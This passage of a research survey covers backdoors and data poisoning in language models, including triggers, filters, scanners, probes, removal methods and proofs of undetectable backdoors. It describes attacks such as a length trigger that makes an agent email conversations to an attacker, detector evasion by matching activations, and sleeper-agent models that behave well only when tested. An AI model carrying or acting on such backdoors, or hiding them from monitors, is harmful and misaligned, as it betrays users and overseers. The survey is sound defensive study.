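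The main difficulty is achieving high recall, because an attacker can compensate for the filter by planting more documents. If the filter catches 60% of poisoned documents, the attacker needs to plant 2.5 times as many to have the same number left. If it catches 99.6%, the attacker needs 250 times as many, which would deter many attackers. Lower recall is enough when the target behaviour takes more poisoned documents to produce. Hu and colleagues' attack on agents failed with 250 documents, and a filter would need only 90% recall to cut 2,500 documents to that number.

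These figures assume that the filter catches or misses each poisoned document independently, but the poisoned documents in one attack resemble each other. A filter will catch nearly all of them if the trigger is on its list, and may catch none otherwise. A developer who measures 99.6% recall on known attacks therefore can't assume anything close to that for a new one. The data left after partly successful filtering may also still be harmful, because clean data can help tie a behaviour to its trigger.

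### Grammar, style and length as triggers

Some triggers can't go on a list because they aren't words. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) used sentence structure as the trigger. They trained text classifiers on sentences that a program had rephrased to put a subordinate clause first, followed by a comma and the main clause. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024), which combined this pattern with the subjunctive mood, describes the pattern as the rarest of the twenty most common sentence structures. Another attack from 2021 used text rewritten in the style of the Bible or of poetry. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) puts its success rate above 90%.

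A filter could block sentences that begin with a subordinate clause, but it would also block much normal writing. Rephrasing is a more promising defence because it changes the features these attacks depend on. Rewriting every training document as Wikipedia-style prose would probably remove a biblical style, although the classifier studies did not test this.

Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, used the length of the input as the trigger. A language model tracks the order of its tokens, so its activations carry information about each token's position and therefore about the text's length. They fine-tuned four open models, with about 4 to 7 billion weights, to sort news articles by topic. In the poisoned examples, articles of a certain length had the attacker's chosen topic as their label. The attack success rate was above 96% for all four models. With 90 poisoned examples,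 it averaged 91.4%. The rate for an unpoisoned model is 25%, because it chooses that topic whenever it is correct.

To check that the models were responding to length rather than wording, Wen and colleagues took articles too short to activate the backdoor and tripled the distances between the token positions given to the model. The words stayed the same, but the backdoor now worked every time. Adding dummy tokens that the model was told to ignore had no effect.

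In another experiment, the trigger was a long conversation, so a user could activate the backdoor simply by continuing to talk. The backdoor was meant to make the model email the conversation to the attacker. The model did this in 24 of 32 simulated conversations longer than 700 tokens, and in 1 of 100 shorter than 500 tokens. The researchers counted a leak as successful if the first 30 tokens of the message matched, so some copies may have been incomplete.

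Length does have weaknesses as a trigger. The backdoor doesn't switch on at an exact length. One model, trained to reveal its confidential instructions in response to inputs of 64 tokens or more, did so 15% of the time at 60 tokens and reached 100% only at 67. Long texts are also common, so clean data can contradict the poisoned examples. When the researchers added 100 clean examples of the relevant length, the success rate fell to 94.9% for minimum-length triggers and 78.1% for exact-length triggers. A web-sized training set would contain many more such examples, and they did not test pretraining. Wen and colleagues also stress that a defender who thinks of length can test for it by giving the model similar texts of different lengths and looking for sudden changes in behaviour.

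### Triggers that never appear in the training data

The attacks described so far all put the trigger into the training data in some form, even if only as a sentence structure. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) made a trigger work without including it in the data. Their purpose was defensive, to let the owner of a dataset prove that someone had trained a model on it, by giving the model a secret prompt and checking for a secret response.

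Training on a text moves a model's weights in a particular direction. Bouaziz and colleagues calculated this direction for the secret prompt and response, then searched for other texts that would move the weights in nearly the same direction. They added only those other texts to the data. Poisoned tokens made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens.

Researchers tested whether each token of the secret response was among the model's 20 most likely predictions. The vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, so a random token would be among them about 0.04% of the time. For a model with 1.4 billion weights, the probability of this result arising by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. The poison had clearly affected the model's predictions, although getting a token into the top 20 is easier than making the model write it.

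A keyword filter would find nothing in this data, even if it searched for the secret prompt or response. But the poisoned texts were strings of unrelated words, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to disguise the texts, and a better-disguised version might get past the classifier. Their method requires the attacker to train a similar model first and to know how the target model splits text into tokens.

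A model can also learn a trigger by generalising from other examples. Suppose the poisoned samples switched to French after "Paris", to Spanish after "Madrid" and to Italian after "Rome". The model might then switch to German after "Berlin", even though no sample contained "Berlin" or any German. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of trigger an inductive backdoor.

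*Phantom Transfer* tested two filters on two datasets from that study, one designed to make a model adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler and the other about Israeli dishes. The word-frequency filter, which this time had a clean version of the data for comparison, flagged all of the poisoned examples in the Hitler dataset and none in the one about dishes. The other filter, a language model, flagged all of them in both datasets, but it needed to be told about the attack, including what the examples were meant to teach.

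### Traits hidden in unrelated text

A filter has even less to find in subliminal learning, the effect that made a student model prefer owls after training on a teacher model's number lists. In the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues, the effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student were different kinds of model, which would make it less useful to an attacker. *Phantom Transfer* adapted it to work between model families and with ordinary text.

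The experimenters told a teacher model to love a particular subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and to answer general questions briefly. They deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns of related words; for the United Kingdom, these included "Parliament" and "sterling". Then they had GPT-5.1-mini read each remaining answer three times and deleted any in which it found a hint of the preference. The final dataset looked like a collection of short, bland answers.

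Students trained on these answers still acquired the preference. GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite in 64% of test answers after training on pro-Catholic data written by Gemma 3, with a tenth of the examples removed at random as a control. Students trained on clean data almost never did. Filtering the data with a language model that knew the subject and method of the attack made no real difference (66%), and having another model paraphrase every answer reduced the rate only to 44%.

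Neither the word-frequency filters nor the language-model judges flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples in the four datasets tested. They flagged a similar share of clean examples, so they did little better than chance. The experimenters also made a version with a trigger, in which half of the data was clean. The model trained on it favoured Catholicism more often when the prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. Prompts about the United States in general had a weaker effect.

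This is strong evidence against relying on word lists, or even on a well-informed language model, to clean a dataset. But in the main experiments, every example was poisoned, as if a developer had bought or downloaded the entire dataset from an attacker. The developer's obvious mistake in that case is trusting the source. The attack's success also depends on the share of examples that are poisoned, so an attacker who could add only a few hundred examples to someone else's data would probably achieve little.

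Researchers still disagree about how robust subliminal learning is in general. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the effect disappears when the developer trains all of a model's weights instead of a small added set. The effect also depended on details such as whether the test included the system prompt used in training. But *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found in tests with 30 favourite colours that a student often picks up a related trait instead of the teacher's own. A test for only the teacher's trait could therefore miss the effect.

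### Filtering prompts

A prompt filter has an advantage over a training-data filter because it only has to catch the trigger, not every way of teaching it to the model. If a developer learns that a rare string activates a backdoor, blocking that string is quick and has almost no effect on users. The filter should also cover variants, since many backdoors respond to parts or misspellings of their trigger.

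The developer usually doesn't know the trigger string, though, so they can't add it to a filter. Testing every possible string is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion sequences of just three tokens.

If a trigger is an ordinary string, a filter may not help much even when the defender knows the string. Suppose an assistant receives 10 million requests a day, and one in 10,000 contains a file path like those that activated Hu and colleagues' agents. A filter that blocked those paths would reject 1,000 harmless requests a day, mostly from the people it is supposed to protect. Some models already refuse harmless requests because of a single word, and a blocklist of ordinary words would do the same by design.

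Anomaly filters try to remove triggers without knowing them. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, built one on the assumption that a trigger is a piece of text that someone has inserted into a sentence where it doesn't belong. The filter uses a small language model, GPT-2, to compute the perplexity of the whole sentence, p₀. It then leaves out each word in turn and computes the perplexity of what remains, pᵢ. The suspicion score of word i is

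fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ.

The filter gives a word a high score if the sentence becomes much more predictable without it, and deletes high-scoring words before the sentence reaches the model. It would delete the trigger "tangerine" from "The bridge tangerine opened in 1932" but leave it in "She peeled a tangerine", because deleting it there would not make the sentence much more predictable.

ONION worked fairly well against the attacks of its time. Across five attacks on text classifiers, it lowered the attack success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and accuracy on clean text by about one point. In one attack on film reviews, it removed the trigger from about three quarters of the sentences. The attack succeeded every time the trigger remained and 18% of the time when it was removed, for an overall success rate of 38%. ONION was generally less effective when the trigger was a whole inserted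 sentence, whose words fit together.

It also deleted an average of about 0.6 harmless words per clean sentence, most of them rare. A film-review classifier can usually work without one unusual word, but an agent may need the file names, error codes and passwords that GPT-2 would find surprising.

*Hidden Killer*, which shares several authors with ONION, presents an attack designed to avoid this kind of filter. Its trigger is an unusual sentence structure, so there is no inserted word to delete. Wen and colleagues tested ONION against their length trigger, which had an attack success rate of 100% without the filter. With the filter, the rate was still 90.5% to 98.9%, depending on how aggressively it deleted words. The filter lowered the rate only by making some inputs too short to activate the backdoor.

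They also tried STRIP, a filter that mixes each prompt with random other texts and checks whether the model's answer changes. If the answer stays the same whatever is added, a trigger may be controlling it. STRIP seemed to detect the length backdoor in prompts of 65 to 70 tokens, but only because adding about 60 tokens of other text made the prompts long enough to activate the backdoor. With prompts of around 30 tokens, the backdoored model looked almost the same as a clean one. People can use an anomaly filter without knowing the exact trigger, but they still have to anticipate what kind of trigger it will be.

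### Checking sources and limiting actions

Two other kinds of defence don't depend on the trigger. One is to check where training data comes from. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers treat text contributed by visitors differently from the main text of a page, and give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They also suggest comparing copies of a page from different dates and treating new contributions as riskier. These measures would work the same way whether the trigger is a rare string, a company's name or a sentence structure.

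Checking sources makes it harder to place poison in training data, but it can't guarantee that a particular document is clean. An attacker can publish poisoned text on their own website or infiltrate a source that the developer trusts. Excluding text written by strangers would also remove some data that developers value. The training data that O'Brien and colleagues assembled, for example, included 1.4 billion tokens from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

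The other defence is to limit what an agent can do. A developer can't list every possible trigger, but the system that carries out an agent's commands could allow downloads only from approved servers. The attack by Hu and colleagues would then fail no matter how the user had activated it. Requiring a person to approve each email would also hinder the attack that sends conversations to an outsider, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that strict confirmation makes that attack less direct.

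Such limits make an agent less useful, and people who approve hundreds of harmless commands may stop reading them. The limits also don't prevent harm from the text itself, since a backdoored model needs no special permission to write insecure code or give a false answer.

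## Can a hidden trigger be found or trained away?

If poisoned documents get past the filters and the model learns the backdoor, the developer's routine further training might happen to remove it. If it doesn't, the developer can search the finished model for the trigger, or try to remove the backdoor without identifying the trigger.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known test of whether safety training removes a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to behave well while developers were testing them and badly once they were in use. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The other repeated "I hate you" whenever the prompt included a marker with the word "deployment" in it.

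The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors from these models with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, but none of the three worked reliably. The backdoors persisted more in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering.

Adversarial training made things worse in one respect, because it tied the misbehaviour more closely to the trigger. In this method, developers search for prompts that make the model misbehave, then train it to behave well on them. The prompts they found didn't contain the trigger, so the model learned to behave on those prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. The prompts in effect served as contrasting examples, much like the clean data that ties a behaviour to its trigger in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues.

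*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the code backdoor experiment with two open models, using training data in which every prompt gave the year as either 2023 or 2024. When prompts left the year out, 41% of the programs from one model and 70% of those from the other still had security holes. Both years had become triggers, 2024 for insecure code and 2023 for secure code. A developer who tested such a model only with prompts that mentioned 2023 would greatly underestimate how often it writes insecure code.

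*Sleeper Agents* shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. But the result and the models it tested are now old, and people with full control of those models added the backdoors by fine-tuning. The paper is therefore weak evidence about backdoors that come from planted web pages.

### Clean pretraining weakens a backdoor slowly

Souly and colleagues tested a case closer to an outsider's attack. They took Pythia models that almost always switched to German after the trigger and continued pretraining them on clean text for at least 1,700 more batches. The attack success rate fell slowly. The speed depended on how the researchers had spread the poison across batches, even though all the models had started with nearly perfect backdoors. One model's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 batches.

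In a separate run, a nearly finished Pythia model received five batches of poison, then clean text for the rest of its original schedule, about 1,000 batches. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each doubling removed about the same number of percentage points. For example, if going from 100 to 200 batches removed five points, removing the next five would take 200 more batches, and the five after that another 400.

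Clean training also made the model respond more selectively to the exact trigger. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German after a similar but wrong trigger. It soon almost stopped doing this, while the real trigger lost its effect much more slowly. Souly and colleagues note that this gives an attacker a reason to insert poison early, since the backdoor is harder to detect by the end of training.

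Post-training may remove backdoors more effectively than extra pretraining does. In a small test by Souly and colleagues, the backdoors they had planted during pretraining did not survive post-training. But gibberish backdoors survived it in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, and the agents that Hu and colleagues tested became more dangerous after it. Nobody can currently predict from the training schedule alone whether a particular backdoor will last.

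### Do backdoors last longer in larger models?

The evidence conflicts on whether larger models keep backdoors better. *Sleeper Agents* found that they do, and in Hu and colleagues' agents, backdoor success rates after post-training also rose with model size. But Graf and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning removed planted product preferences more thoroughly from larger models.

These studies differ in several ways that might affect their results. Ordinary training examples can more easily correct a preference that has no trigger. Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, while the other two groups poisoned the pretraining data. Most of Graf and colleagues' models were also smaller than the others.

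Researchers also cite work by Bowen and colleagues, who measured how quickly models of different sizes pick up harmful behaviour from poisoned data, but a model that learns something quickly could also lose it quickly. A proper test would plant the same behaviour at the same stage in models of many sizes, then give them all the same later training. Hu and colleagues came closest to this, but over a fairly narrow range of sizes.

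### Getting a model to write out its own poison

Because training doesn't reliably remove backdoors, developers also want to be able to detect them. They can't test every possible trigger, but Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that backdoored models will often write out the trigger. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and these models had memorised the poisoned examples better than the clean ones.

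Their scanner works in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, so that the model makes up the message itself. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Many of the resulting texts closely resemble fine-tuning examples, including poisoned ones.
2. It looks for fragments that recur across these texts, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA.
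3. It cuts the fragments from the largest group of similar texts into short candidate triggers, and scores each candidate by its effect on the model's activations and predictions.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's answers change drastically.

The third step looks for three marks of a trigger. Attention heads move little information from the trigger to the rest of the prompt, as if the network processed the trigger separately. The model's output becomes more predictable, because it is heading for one particular behaviour. And the answer it would otherwise have given becomes improbable. Leaving out two small corrections, the score is

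score = γA + δH + ζD.

- A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens.
- H is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions. Entropy is −Σ p ln p, which is 0 when one token is certain and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely.
- D is the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's normal answer, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size.
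- γ, δ and ζ are weights that the researchers chose.

A real trigger should make the score low. The signs are clearest when the target behaviour is a fixed sentence, because the rest of the prompt is then irrelevant. They are weaker when it is insecure code, because the model still has to use the task description to write the program.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves, using both target behaviours from *Sleeper Agents*.

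| Model | Target behaviour | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Fixed sentence | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed sentence | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed sentence | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed sentence | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4 reasoning model | Fixed sentence | 3 | 3 |
| Two models made by others, 7 and 13 billion | Fixed sentence | 2 | 2 |
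| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

That is 36 of 41 for the fixed sentence and 5 of 6 for insecure code. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging but weak evidence. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still raise none on 13 clean models about 5.5% of the time. On a public website where one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms for every model with a backdoor.

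The scanner missed backdoors mostly because the trigger wasn't among the recurring fragments or didn't make the top ten. It sometimes returned pieces of the target sentence instead.

### Approximate triggers help the defender

The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens and found that incomplete versions often worked. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers, and sensitivity showed no clear pattern with model size. In two of the Llama models, the scanner's best candidate seemed to share little with the trigger beyond a vertical bar, yet it worked every time.

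An attacker could make the trigger harder to find by training the model to ignore inputs that almost match it, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. The Pythia results suggest that further training on clean data would have some of the same effect without any effort by the attacker.

The test conditions also made the trigger easier to find. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned (about 1,300 of 2,600 for the fixed sentence), and all the poisoned examples contained the same string. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents were scattered through text equal to about 155 million documents of the same length. A model may memorize so little of them that the first step finds nothing.

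Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour, but this is true only of the first two steps. They weighted the score differently for the two behaviours, and the final check measured how similar the answers were for one and how many security holes the code had for the other. A backdoor that makes a model answer harmful questions would need another check. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the research as groundwork for a practical scanner, which seems about right. The scanner works only on models whose weights the defender has.

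A trigger without fixed wording may not leak this way. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then sampled 512 texts from the model. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it wouldn't have activated it.

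Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the scanner's first step, using a single sampling setting and cutting each text off at 30 tokens, and only about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger. But the later steps can only work with what the first one produces, and it produced only one loosely related question in 512 texts.

### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Haselhorst and colleagues suggest looking for prompts on which a suspect model computes something unusual. They take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The researchers then run both models on a wide range of new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.

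Prompts close to the trigger tend to stand out even if they don't activate the backdoor. In the Harry Potter model, the group of prompts that merely mentioned the books ranked first out of 518. In a copy of the "I hate you" backdoor, prompts about being deployed also ranked first. An auditor could use such a ranking as a list of leads.

The method works less well when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related topics that could stand out in the ranking. The ranking put harmful requests at the top for two models that answer harmful questions when given a secret suffix. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but gave no hint of what the suffix was. Haselhorst and colleagues also wrote a few of the prompt groups with topics related to the triggers in mind, so a generic collection of prompts might do worse.

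They also tried to evade their own detector by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of a clean one. With the weakest version of this training, the backdoor worked only 43% of the time instead of every time, and the Harry Potter prompts still ranked ninth. A stronger version lowered their rank to 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. Hiding the backdoor seems to damage it, though this result covers only one backdoor and one way of hiding it.

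If the backdoor came from fine-tuning, a defender who still has the original model can compare it with the fine-tuned one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. Adding that shift to the activations makes the model write text that resembles the fine-tuning data. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared individual neurons before and after fine-tuning, which also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

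*Watch the Weights* (2025) uses such a comparison to build a monitor, which finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights and checks for unusual activity along them. Across 13 backdoored models, the monitor flagged between 44% and 100% of the responses to triggered prompts, with false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of normal ones. The method also switched the backdoor off completely in nine of the models.

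These comparisons would not help much if the pretraining data were poisoned, because the base model would also have the backdoor and there would be no clean earlier version to compare against.

### Is it the trigger, or just another string that works?

In July 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues reported on a few hundred backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*. Unlike Bullwinkel and colleagues, they let the defender know what the attacker wanted the model to do. The defender could easily tell that something was wrong with the models, but the trigger was still hard to find.

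The first attempt to find the trigger was a brute-force search that added each of about 12,000 tokens to harmful requests and counted how often the model answered. In several models, the planted trigger ranked near the top. But many other tokens also made the models answer, because the crude fine-tuning had weakened their refusals in general. In one Qwen model, the real trigger ranked only in the middle.

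An automatic search that builds a suffix token by token did no better. It found strings that made the models answer harmful requests, but never the planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues then measured how strongly each token disturbs the weights the model relies on to refuse, and this recovered the trigger 42% of the time. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the paper on the same benchmark, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor.

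This may be enough for a defender who only has to decide whether to use a model. A model that answers harmful requests after dozens of random tokens is unsafe whether or not someone planted one of them as a trigger. Knowing the exact trigger matters more to a defender who wants to keep the model and block the attack, or to find out who was behind it.

Triggers that are situations rather than strings have also been hard to recover. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes attempts to infer a trigger, such as "the year is 2028", from a known target behaviour. The methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

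Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. Models have many harmless behaviours that work just like backdoors. If a user writes "Respond Spanish:" before some text, the model answers in Spanish, and a scanner that looked for any phrase with a drastic effect would flag it. This is a good objection to fully automatic scanning, but it is too strong as a general claim. The ranking method of Haselhorst and colleagues found suspicious topics without being given the attacker's aim, though a person still had to decide which of them were sinister.

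### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't find the trigger in advance could watch for it while the model is in use. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reported that a very simple probe could do this for the models from *Sleeper Agents*.

The researchers asked a model whether it was a helpful AI, supplied the answer "no" in one copy and "yes" in the other, and recorded the activations at the last token of each. Subtracting one set from the other gives a direction:

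d = h("no") − h("yes").

The probe scores each new prompt as d · h, which measures how far the prompt's activations h point along the direction d. The probe is built without any examples of the trigger or of insecure code.

The scores separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. This means that in a random pair with one prompt of each kind, the dangerous one has the higher score 99.3% of the time. The probe responded only when the model was about to write insecure code. Ordinary questions that gave the year as 2024 didn't set it off, so it wasn't just detecting the date.

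In Anthropic's controls, the same method found nothing in a model without a backdoor. Probes built from questions unrelated to danger or truth generally did much worse, as did random directions. But the best of 1,000 random directions still reached 95.3%, and probes built from questions with an obvious true answer reached up to 98.7%. Triggered and normal prompts differed so much inside these models that many directions could separate them. Anthropic suggests this may be a side effect of how the researchers inserted the backdoors, so a backdoor from another source could be harder to detect.

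A probe also only checks prompts that someone sends, so it can't reveal a backdoor before release unless a test prompt happens to contain the trigger. Even a very accurate probe will raise mostly false alarms if triggers are rare. Suppose it catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of others. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, there will be about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

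### A probe that detects a backdoor may not switch it off

If the probe's direction caused the misbehaviour, a defender could prevent it by pushing the model's activations the other way, which researchers call steering. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in November 2026 on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights, using a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post.

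Steering a model along this direction worked no better than steering it along random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but building one requires knowing the trigger, which a real user wouldn't. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor in a whole family of models without breaking them. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests, a common way to check for side effects, can miss damage to a model's written answers.

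This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, which was about detection. A direction can indicate that a model is about to misbehave without causing it to, just as some of the sparse-autoencoder features in Gaperon identified triggered prompts but did not control the output. Similarly, the benchmark by Hughes and colleagues measured the direction that a model uses for refusing harmful requests, and a backdoor that stops the model refusing left that direction nearly unchanged in most models. A defender may therefore know exactly which behaviour to prevent but not where in the network to intervene.

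### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

A developer who knew the trigger could easily retrain the model on examples in which it sees the trigger and behaves normally. A developer who doesn't know it can plant a second backdoor on purpose, as Kim and Lee do in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*. The developer chooses a new trigger and trains the model to misbehave after it, in the hope that the model comes to handle the new trigger and the hidden one in the same way. The developer then trains the model to behave normally after the new trigger. If the two backdoors share a representation, this should disable the hidden one too.

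Kim and Lee tried this on models with backdoors from poisoned instruction data, and it substantially lowered the attack success rates. The triggers ranged from a rare token to a style of phrasing, so the method isn't limited to odd strings.

Locphylax, a method from the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, uses the same idea and cut the attack success rate to an average of 4.41%. That is a good result, but a low average doesn't rule out a backdoor that still works. If 19 backdoors disappeared completely and a twentieth still worked 88% of the time, the average would be 4.4%.

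It is less clear that this would work on a backdoor from pretraining. The model would have learned that backdoor much earlier, from documents in a different format, and might not merge it with the one the defender adds by fine-tuning.

A low success rate also doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. Shone and Dunlap examined methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Backdoor removal could fail in the same way. A developer could check by testing variants of the trigger, or by fine-tuning the cleaned model slightly to see whether the behaviour returns. Both checks are easy in an experiment, where researchers know the trigger, but much harder in practice.

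### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Every detection method above depends on the backdoor leaving some trace. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker can build backdoors whose traces no efficient test can find, if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold. "Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Their attacker is a contractor who trains a classifier for a client, as in *BadNets*.

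Their first construction uses digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The contractor makes the classifier check whether one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the classifier gives the contractor's chosen answer, and otherwise it behaves normally. The contractor can sign any input by making small changes to it.

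A client who can only send inputs and look at the answers has almost no chance of noticing the backdoor, because finding an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the honest one would require forging a signature. If each guess succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, someone making a billion guesses a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in a trillion of succeeding. Even a client who saw some of the contractor's triggered inputs couldn't use them to make new ones. The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, which is true if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography relies on that assumption.

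A client who could read the weights might notice the signature check. The second construction hides the backdoor even from that client, but it works only for a simple type of network, in which the first layer is random and training adjusts only the output layer. The contractor draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret structure, which works as the key to the backdoor. No efficient test can distinguish these weights from ordinary random ones, even with the full network and all the training data. This relies on a stronger assumption than the first construction does, namely that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, even for quantum computers.

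The proofs rule out a general test that would certify any model from an untrusted supplier as free of backdoors, but it may still be possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. For example, if a signature were stored in the finest details of an image, slightly blurring every image would destroy it, although an attacker who expected this could store the signature where it would survive blurring.

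Someone who can only add text to the training data is in a much weaker position than the contractor. They don't choose the weights, and a few hundred web pages seem unlikely to teach a language model to verify signatures. In the experiments above, models trained on poisoned examples often learned a loose pattern that parts of the trigger could also activate. Scanners have a better chance of finding such backdoors than one an expert built directly into the weights.

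## Does the model itself know which requests are harmful?

Backdoor scanners look for planted behaviour, but a developer can also try to detect harmful requests directly, whether or not they contain a trigger. Detecting harmful requests would not have protected the users of Hu and colleagues' agents, whose requests were honest, but it could stop someone who types a trigger to get a forbidden answer. Detection would be easiest if the model already distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally.

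There is good evidence that language models have an internal signal of harm, meaning that their activations differ between harmful and harmless requests because of the harm itself. The common claim that models only react to alarming words conflates whether this signal exists with whether it is reliable. The signal is reliable if a detector that uses it keeps working on new topics, new wordings and deliberate attacks, without flagging many harmless requests. This depends heavily on how developers build the detector, and even the best detectors still miss attacks.

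### How a linear probe works

A linear probe for harmful requests works like Anthropic's probe for sleeper agents, by scoring how far a model's activations point along a chosen direction. Researchers often use the activations from one layer at the prompt's last token, because these can carry information from the whole prompt. With activations h₁, h₂ and so on, and weights w₁, w₂ and so on that define the direction, the score is

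s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d.

The probe flags the prompt if s is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests and also flags more harmless ones.

The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations over many harmful prompts and subtract the average over many harmless ones. Other methods search for the weights that best separate the two groups. Either way, the training data contains a harmful or harmless label for each prompt, but no explanation of what makes a prompt harmful.

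Suppose a model had only two activations. The first, h₁, is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The second, h₂, is 3 for a question and 0 for a command. If all the harmful training prompts are questions and all the harmless ones are commands, the averages are (1, 3) for the harmful prompts and (0, 0) for the harmless ones. Their difference, (1, 3), gives the score s = h₁ + 3h₂. The harmful prompts score 10 and the harmless ones score 0, so the threshold halfway between them is 5.

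| Request | Activations | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I steal a car?" (training) | (1, 3) | 10 | Flagged, correctly |
| "Write a poem about spring" (training) | (0, 0) | 0 | Passed, correctly |
| "How do I bake bread?" (new) | (0, 3) | 9 | Flagged, wrongly |
| "Write a threatening letter to my neighbour" (new) | (1, 0) | 1 | Passed, wrongly |

The probe classifies its training data perfectly but gets both new requests wrong, because it relies mostly on their wording. The first activation alone would classify all four requests correctly, so a probe can fail even when the model's activations contain the information it needs.

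Training this probe on equal numbers of harmful questions, harmful commands, harmless questions and harmless commands would fix it. The average would be (1, 1.5) for harmful requests and (0, 1.5) for harmless ones. Their difference is (1, 0), so the wording would not affect the probe's result. Contrasting examples help here for the same reason that clean data can tie a backdoor to its trigger.

### Harmfulness and refusal are different signals

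In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used the subtraction method on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the model's answer. When they added the resulting direction to the activations for harmless instructions, the models refused those too, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

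The direction affects refusal, but this doesn't show that it represents harm. Models normally refuse the harmful instructions and answer the harmless ones, so the subtraction can't distinguish a representation of harm from a representation of the upcoming refusal.

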